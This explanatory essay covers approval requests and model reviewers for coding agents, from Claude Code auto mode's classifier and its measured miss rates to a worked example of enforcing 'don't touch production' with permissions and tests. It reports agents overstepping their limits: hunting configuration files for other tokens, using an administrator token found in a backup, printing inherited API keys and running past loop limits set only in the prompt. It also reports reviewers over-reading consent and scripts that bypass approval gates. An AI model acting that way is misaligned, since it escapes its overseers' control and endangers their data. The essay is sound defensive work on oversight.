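Claude Code users accept nearly every request for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93 percent in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97 percent in August. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, since a careful person would also accept 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do object to some kinds of request.

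Many people turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline, so a harness shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants to approve the same thing in future.

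To test people's attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than they are at work. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated alternative.

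People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the ones that went beyond their request. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each approval prompt described the action in plain language. The actions were also milder. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport, but only one in five let it post publicly that they were travelling.

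In another group, a model first sorted the 18 actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46.1 percent of the time, so the weak point was their decisions rather than the model's sorting.

### What an approval request has to show

Most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That is often too little information to judge the request. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Requests like this contributed to 31 of the 290 incident reports.

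Suppose an agent wants to clear some old orders and the harness shows this:

```text
Run this command?   psql -f cleanup.sql
```

The person can't tell which database the command will reach or what it will delete. A better request for the same command would be:

```text
Delete 1,842 of the 1,950 rows in "orders" on shop-live?
Newest row affected: today, 09:12
Your request: "clear out the old test orders"
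Undo: restore last night's backup and lose today's orders
If you refuse: the agent changes nothing and reports back
```

Anyone who reads the second line will suspect these are real orders. The fourth line follows a suggestion by Salerno and colleagues that requests should show whether the user can recover from the action.

The harness or the database should supply the target and the row count, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging would pass its mistake on to the person approving the action. The approval should cover only the action shown, so that a changed command needs a new approval.

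Some harm comes from a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent may export a customer list to a file, compress the file, and later attach it to a message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four designs for approval requests. To reveal this kind of harm, the fullest design links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

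Better requests take longer to read, so a team also needs fewer of them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies and found that cutting the number of requests helps only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. That result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire.

### How a model reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for user approval with review by a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In March 2026 the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Codex also has a model reviewer, which Barbaste and colleagues found in its source code.

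In auto mode, each tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's permission rules, except for very broad allow rules such as one covering every Python command. It lets file reads and searches through.
2. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits with version control.
3. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
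4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier looks at the call again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. The harness runs the call or returns a refusal with the reason. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it turns to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because a web page might contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that the classifier lacks some facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

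This separation makes a model reviewer stronger than another line in the agent's prompt. An agent deep in a task may try any way to finish it, but the reviewer doesn't have that goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS found one. The classifier's rules forbid that search unless the user has authorised it.

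### The error rates, and how Anthropic measured them

A reviewer can block a harmless action (a false positive) or allow a dangerous one (a false negative). Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. It measured false negatives on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach allowed | Synthetic leaks allowed |
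|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both decisions, as in the product | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second decision removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this exchange to keep the agent working.

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant one for someone worried about an overeager agent, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

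In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push.

In one later test, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. In another, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a third, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant hostile instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because on average only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission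 checks off.

### What outside researchers found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, reported far worse figures. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode allowed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier allowed 70.3 percent of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones.

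Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose hard cases. The result is still a reason to avoid vague instructions such as "Ask before a risky change," which leaves both the classifier and the agent to infer what counts as risky.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much access a reviewer would allow beyond a task's needs. They offered it unnecessary calls, such as a payment to an unknown account, and gave the most harmful ones the most weight. Auto mode allowed 30 percent of this unneeded access. Four research systems using the same model allowed 8 to 11 percent, but they also refused between 5 and 32 percent of legitimate calls on a shared set, compared with at most 2.5 percent for auto mode. Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls its agent issued.

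Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger. Harm occurred in 14.8 percent of them, compared with 19.7 percent for an agent with no approval step. When the danger was hidden inside a tool the agent had to run, the rates were 62.7 percent with auto mode and 71.6 percent without approval. The researchers replaced both the agent's model and the classifier's with other companies' models, so these figures don't describe the product as sold. The runs without approval also used a different harness.

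### Does a model reviewer repeat the original mistake?

Vyskočil and colleagues think it does. They argue that someone who can trick one agent into a harmful action may also be able to trick two. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner object that commercial products often force users to choose between constant requests and a model reviewer they can barely control. The misread consent in Anthropic's own tests supports the critics, since a model again interpreted an ordinary sentence too generously.

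The case for model review is that broad rules, such as "don't send anything embarrassing", have no exact control, which is why Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement for them. Without a model reviewer, a team has to rely on the agent alone or on a human approver who may have stopped reading the requests.

A reviewer also differs from an instruction in one important way: the harness enforces its refusals. For a forbidden action to go through, the agent has to attempt it and the reviewer has to miss it. Take the earlier agent that breaks a rule on one occasion in 1,000, and a reviewer that misses 17 percent of violations. Over 1,000 occasions, the chance of at least one violation getting through is

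1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.17)^1000 ≈ 16 percent,

compared with 63 percent without a reviewer. At the 81 percent miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured, it is about 56 percent. The improvement therefore depends heavily on how clear the user's request was, and the requests that confuse the agent are likely to confuse the reviewer as well.

Some of a reviewer's errors come from missing facts, and those are easier to fix. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a disposable container with no network, records what changed, and shows the record to a model. The system then keeps or reverses the changes. In one task, `make migrate` also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper blocked it because the record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. With such a record, the reviewing model blocked 1.0 percent of the harmless versions of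 the hidden-danger tasks, down from 61.8 percent without it. Harm also fell, from 17.6 to 7.8 percent. Caper can't take back an email or undo a change to a remote database, so it doesn't help with the actions that most need care.

The critics are therefore right about "never delete production data", because a restricted account enforces that rule exactly. For rules about tone or judgement, they show that a model reviewer is unreliable but don't offer a better one. Willison (2026) takes a similar position in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to tools or data that can do harm.

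### Choosing a person, a model or no permission

The sorting procedure ends with rules that need a judge. Which judge to use depends on how bad one mistake would be and how often the agent needs to take the action.

| | The team can repair a mistake | A mistake is severe or permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely needs the action | A model reviewer, or a person | A person, who sees the target, the effect and the way to undo it |
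| The agent needs it many times a day | A model reviewer | No permission, until someone changes the task |

Even with auto mode available, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

Nobody has established how many requests a person can judge well in a day. A handful is a sensible ceiling, since few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command even early in a session. If an agent would need approval more often than that, it can prepare a batch and ask once. A person can check every client message if there are six a day. A support desk with 400 replies a day could have a model review them and pass the doubtful ones to a person, but the agent should send replies only if the desk can accept an occasional embarrassing one.

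Some people already rely on a model reviewer without having chosen one, because auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In auto mode, deny and ask rules still apply before the classifier reviews an action, so a team that wants a person to approve each release can write an ask rule for the release command.

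A team can test its reviewers with Anthropic's method. Every few weeks, someone adds a request that looks dangerous but runs nothing, such as a deletion on shop-live, and records whether the reviewer refuses it. If a human reviewer approves two of these in a row, the team should take the permission away or cut the number of requests.

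## Making "don't touch production" hold: a worked example and its tests

In this invented example, a six-person company sells seats on boat trips through its website. It has a live database, a staging copy with masked customer names, and a coding agent that a developer runs on her laptop. The team has agreed to a freeze from Friday to Sunday, the busiest weekend of the season. On Friday morning, a migration fails on staging. The developer asks the agent to repair it and adds, "We're in a freeze until Monday, so don't touch production."

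The migration should stop two customers from booking the same seat:

```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings
  ADD CONSTRAINT one_booking_per_seat UNIQUE (trip_id, seat);
```

PostgreSQL won't create the constraint because some seats already appear twice. A quick repair would keep the older row of each pair and delete the newer one. But the older row is often a cancelled booking, so on the live database this would delete bookings that customers have paid for. A better repair deletes nothing and ignores cancelled bookings:

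```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_booking_per_seat
  ON bookings (trip_id, seat) WHERE status <> 'cancelled';
```

The agent can write and test this on staging. It needs to know only one thing from the live database: whether any seat has two active bookings, which would make the index fail on release.

### What "production" and "touch" cover

Nobody can enforce the developer's sentence until the team lists what it covers. For this team, "production" means:

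- the database `booking` on the server 10.0.8.5, and its backups
- the live environment at the hosting company
- the `main` branch, because the hosting company releases whatever arrives there and runs its migrations
- the live keys for the payment and email services
- a nightly script that copies live records to staging, using a live password

The keys and the script are easy to overlook because both are on the staging server. If the staging app holds the live payment key, a test there can refund a real customer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) warns that listing the tools named in a prompt misses such indirect routes. An agent that can't delete a backup directly may be able to do so by fetching an administrator's stored token or by using another service. In this example, an agent that can edit the nightly script can run any command on the live database that night.

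"Touch" needs to be defined as a list of operations. The agent may change anything in the staging database, push to its own branch, and read the code and an export that shows the structure of the live tables but not their rows. It may not change live data, read backups, push to `main` or release anything. The agent gets the export because too little access also causes mistakes. Jarmak cites one company's account of a year of agent deployments, in which agents with very narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information.

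The sentence also combines a ban on releases, which ends on Monday morning, with a ban on changing live data, which continues after that. If the team treats both as "the freeze", someone may lift the data ban on Monday too.

The team allows two exceptions. If the website breaks over the weekend, the operations lead can release a fix by hand. The agent may also query the live database to count seats with two active bookings. For this, the operations lead opens an account for one hour that can read only the trip, seat and status columns. Jarmak recommends limiting write access to one named operation on one target for a limited time, and the same approach works equally well for a brief look at live data.

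### A measure for each route

| Route | With only the sentence | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The agent can read the live password in the developer's settings file | The agent has its own machine, and the live server accepts only the one-hour count account from there |
| Release | The agent can push to `main` | The repository rejects the agent's pushes to `main`, and automatic release is off until Monday |
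| Hosting company | The developer's login can delete the live volume | The agent's token covers staging only |
| Nightly script | The agent can edit it | It runs on a machine the agent can't log in to |
| Payments and email | Staging holds live keys | Staging holds test keys |
| Backups | The hosting login can delete them | They are in a separate account, with no login on the agent's machine |

The developer keeps an instruction, so that the agent doesn't spend an hour discovering these limits one error at a time:

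```markdown
Repair migration 0042 on the staging database, booking at 10.0.8.21.
Push only to the branch fix-0042. The repository rejects pushes to main.
You have no login for live data. If you need a fact about it, write the query
and ask me.
If a system refuses a command, don't look for another way in. Stop and give me
the exact error.
```

### The removal test

To find out what protects the data, the team removes the instruction and asks the agent to perform the forbidden operation. The test runs in a disposable copy, with a throwaway "live" server that holds made-up bookings and has the same accounts and connection rules as the real one. Jarmak warns that testing a gate in production can cause an incident, because the command would go through if the limit were missing.

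The tester deletes the instruction from the prompt and from every rule file, including the personal one, and writes, "Delete the duplicate bookings from the live database." If only the sentence protected the data, nothing stops the agent's command, and the database reports something like this:

```text
DELETE 214
```

With the new arrangement, the server rejects the connection:

```text
psql: error: connection to server at "10.0.9.5", port 5432 failed:
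FATAL:  no pg_hba.conf entry for host "10.0.9.30", user "booking_agent",
database "booking", no encryption
```

Models often refuse to damage a production database even when no rule forbids it. No command then reaches the server, so the refusal doesn't show whether the limit works. The tester should therefore also log in as the agent's user and type the command by hand.

A test can also produce an error for the wrong reason, such as a mistyped address. Jarmak's remedy is to test both that permitted actions succeed and that forbidden ones fail.

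| Account | Action | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Delete a booking on the "live" server | The server rejects the connection |
| Agent | Run the repaired migration on staging | It works |
| Agent | Push to `fix-0042`, then to `main` | The repository accepts only the push to `fix-0042` |
| Agent | Edit the nightly script, then delete a backup | Both attempts fail |
| Count account | Count seats with two active bookings | It works |
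| Count account | Read a customer's name, then delete a row | The database refuses both |

The arrangement passes only if every row gives the required result, including the rows for permitted actions. A developer who can't get the migration done will soon give the agent her old password again.

The copy may differ from the live system, so the tester can also try to open a connection from the agent's machine to the live server and close it at once. This does no harm if the connection succeeds.

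Another useful check is to print the environment variables that the agent inherits. Dhuri designed an experiment about credentials and later found that the test setup had left API keys for four companies in every agent's environment. One agent listed its environment and printed the keys for all four.

If a limit depends on a hook or a policy engine, the tester should switch off each program the limit needs and repeat the test. Jarmak did this with a personal approval queue and found that scripts could bypass the human reviewer when a component was missing.

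### The log entry and the agent's next step

When a system refuses an agent's request, it should record the refusal in its own log, with the account and the time. Otherwise, nobody will know that the agent made the request.

The tester then restores the instruction and gives the agent a task in which a request will be refused. In one test in Dhuri's experiment, a service refused the agents' requests, and the agents ended all 30 gated runs by reporting the refusal, with or without a rule file. In another test, an agent sent seven forbidden requests, including one with an administrator's token from a backup file, although its rule file prohibited using credentials it hadn't received for the task. If the boat company's agent also uses a token it wasn't given, the team should find out where the token came from and remove it.

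Logs are better evidence of this than the agent's final message. Dhuri's automatic text search caught only 7 of the 28 messages in which agents had asked a person before a destructive action. A completed task isn't evidence of safe behaviour either. Jarmak cites a benchmark with planted risks in which 66 percent of 6,560 runs both completed the task and triggered a warning sign for unsafe behaviour.

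The tester also has to confirm which limits were on during each run. Dhuri noted on three days that the launch script matched the plan, but an error had put the gate in front of the wrong runs. Dhuri didn't find it until November, almost three weeks after the experiment, when reading the gate's logs. For the removal test, the team should save the agent's full context and search it for the deleted sentence.

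### Restoring a backup against the clock

A team member who didn't set up the backups now restores last night's copy to a new server, using only the written notes. Timing starts when someone announces that the data is gone. Finding the login takes 20 minutes, the restore takes 52, and checking the result takes 15, so the company would be without its bookings for 87 minutes. To check the result, the team member compares the number of bookings per day with an earlier report, looks for the newest booking, and starts the website using the restored copy.

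The drill also shows how much data would be missing. If the backup ran at 03:00, the deletion happened at 17:00 and customers make 30 bookings an hour, the backup lacks

14 × 30 = 420 bookings.

If the team also archives the database's change log every minute, it should lose fewer than one on average.

The restored server needs the same refusal tests as the old one. PostgreSQL's ordinary export of a single database omits the server's accounts and connection rules, so a new server may accept connections that the old one rejected. The team's settings and scripts need a backup too. Jarmak found that all thirteen instruction packages behind one of her agent workflows existed only as local files, with no backup.

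### What a clean test of the sentence can establish

Suppose the team had kept only the sentence and tested it by running the agent many times. As before, the chance of no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the violation rate per run. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

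The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Dhuri's figure for zero attempts in 15 runs is 22 percent instead of 18 because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5 percent for error at each end.

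Even after 300 clean runs, the true violation rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, an agent that gets 200 such tasks a year has a 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent, chance of at least one violation. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show it. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 percent. If the team rewords the rule, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different sentence. Jarmak points out that assessing some rare, serious failures would take more observations than a team could ever collect, and argues that an agent can't earn more freedom for actions that risk them through a clean record.

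Showing that a sentence has some effect takes far fewer runs. In the 76 paired scenarios from Qu and colleagues, Claude Code overstepped in 13 without the statement of scope and in none with it. If the statement had no effect, the chance of all 13 differences pointing the same way would be 2 × 0.5^13, or about 0.02 percent. But even with zero violations in 76 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.9 percent.

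Checking a permission needs no repeated runs. The operations lead can ask the live database whether the count account may delete bookings:

```sql
SELECT has_table_privilege('booking_count', 'bookings', 'DELETE');
```

The query returns `f`, for false, so PostgreSQL will refuse any `DELETE` the account sends to that table under its own rights, until someone changes those rights. The account might still be able to blank out rows with `UPDATE`, switch to a more powerful role, or call a function that runs with its owner's rights. The query also doesn't show whether the agent's machine holds another password or whether a release runs a migration. The one-hour limit has a gap too, because PostgreSQL checks a password's expiry only at login. If the password expires at 15:00, a session that began at 14:59 continues.

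Inspection therefore gives an exact answer to a narrow question. The team still needs the list of routes, and still needs to try them.

### When to test again

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | The agent's response to a refusal, and any test of the instruction alone |
| The harness or its settings | Every refusal that depends on the harness, including with its helper programs switched off |
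| A credential, role or service address | The whole table of permitted and forbidden actions |
| The rule file | Whether it loads, and the agent's response to a refusal |
| The backup method, or much more data | The restore drill |

A nightly script can run the hand-typed commands against the disposable copy. The boat company should also repeat the branch test on Monday, after the operations lead turns automatic release back on, because from then on only the repository's block will stop the agent's code from going live without a person's approval.

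### Auditing another team's "cannot"

Someone who has to judge a claim such as "our agent can't delete customer data" can ask for the following:

1. The name of the system that refuses, and the exact error it returns.
2. A demonstration in a disposable copy, with the instruction removed and the agent's own credentials in use.
3. The list of routes to the data, including releases, scheduled scripts and other services that act for the agent.
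4. The names of the people who can change the limit, and proof that the agent can't.
5. The result when the program that makes the check crashes.
6. The date of the last test, and what has changed since.
7. The date and duration of the last restore.

A team that says "it knows not to" or "it has never done that" is probably relying on instructions alone to keep the agent out of production. A compliance rate is another sign, because the team wouldn't need one if the agent lacked permission. Other signs are that the team shows a rule file when asked for evidence that the system refused a request, or quotes the agent's own assurance that it has no access.

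The auditor should check claims about numeric limits and approvals especially carefully. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which agents working in loops ran past limits that only the prompt stated, and one reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30. A counter in the harness would have stopped it at 30. For approvals, the auditor should ask what blocks the action until a person answers. In Yan's study, a language model found a built-in control for 31.5 percent of rules about destructive commands but only 6.9 percent of rules about authorisation and approval. Both figures are rough and probably too high.

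*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a tentative count across 10,008 projects, in which fewer than 1 percent of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries. A file without them doesn't prove that limits are missing, since they may be in the database or the hosting account. An auditor will therefore learn more from seeing a forbidden action refused than from reading the file.

A well-supported claim is usually narrower than "the agent can't touch production". The boat company could say, "On Thursday we tried all six routes from the agent's machine, and each failed. After the operations lead opens the account, the agent can count double bookings for one hour. We last restored a backup on Wednesday, and it took 87 minutes."
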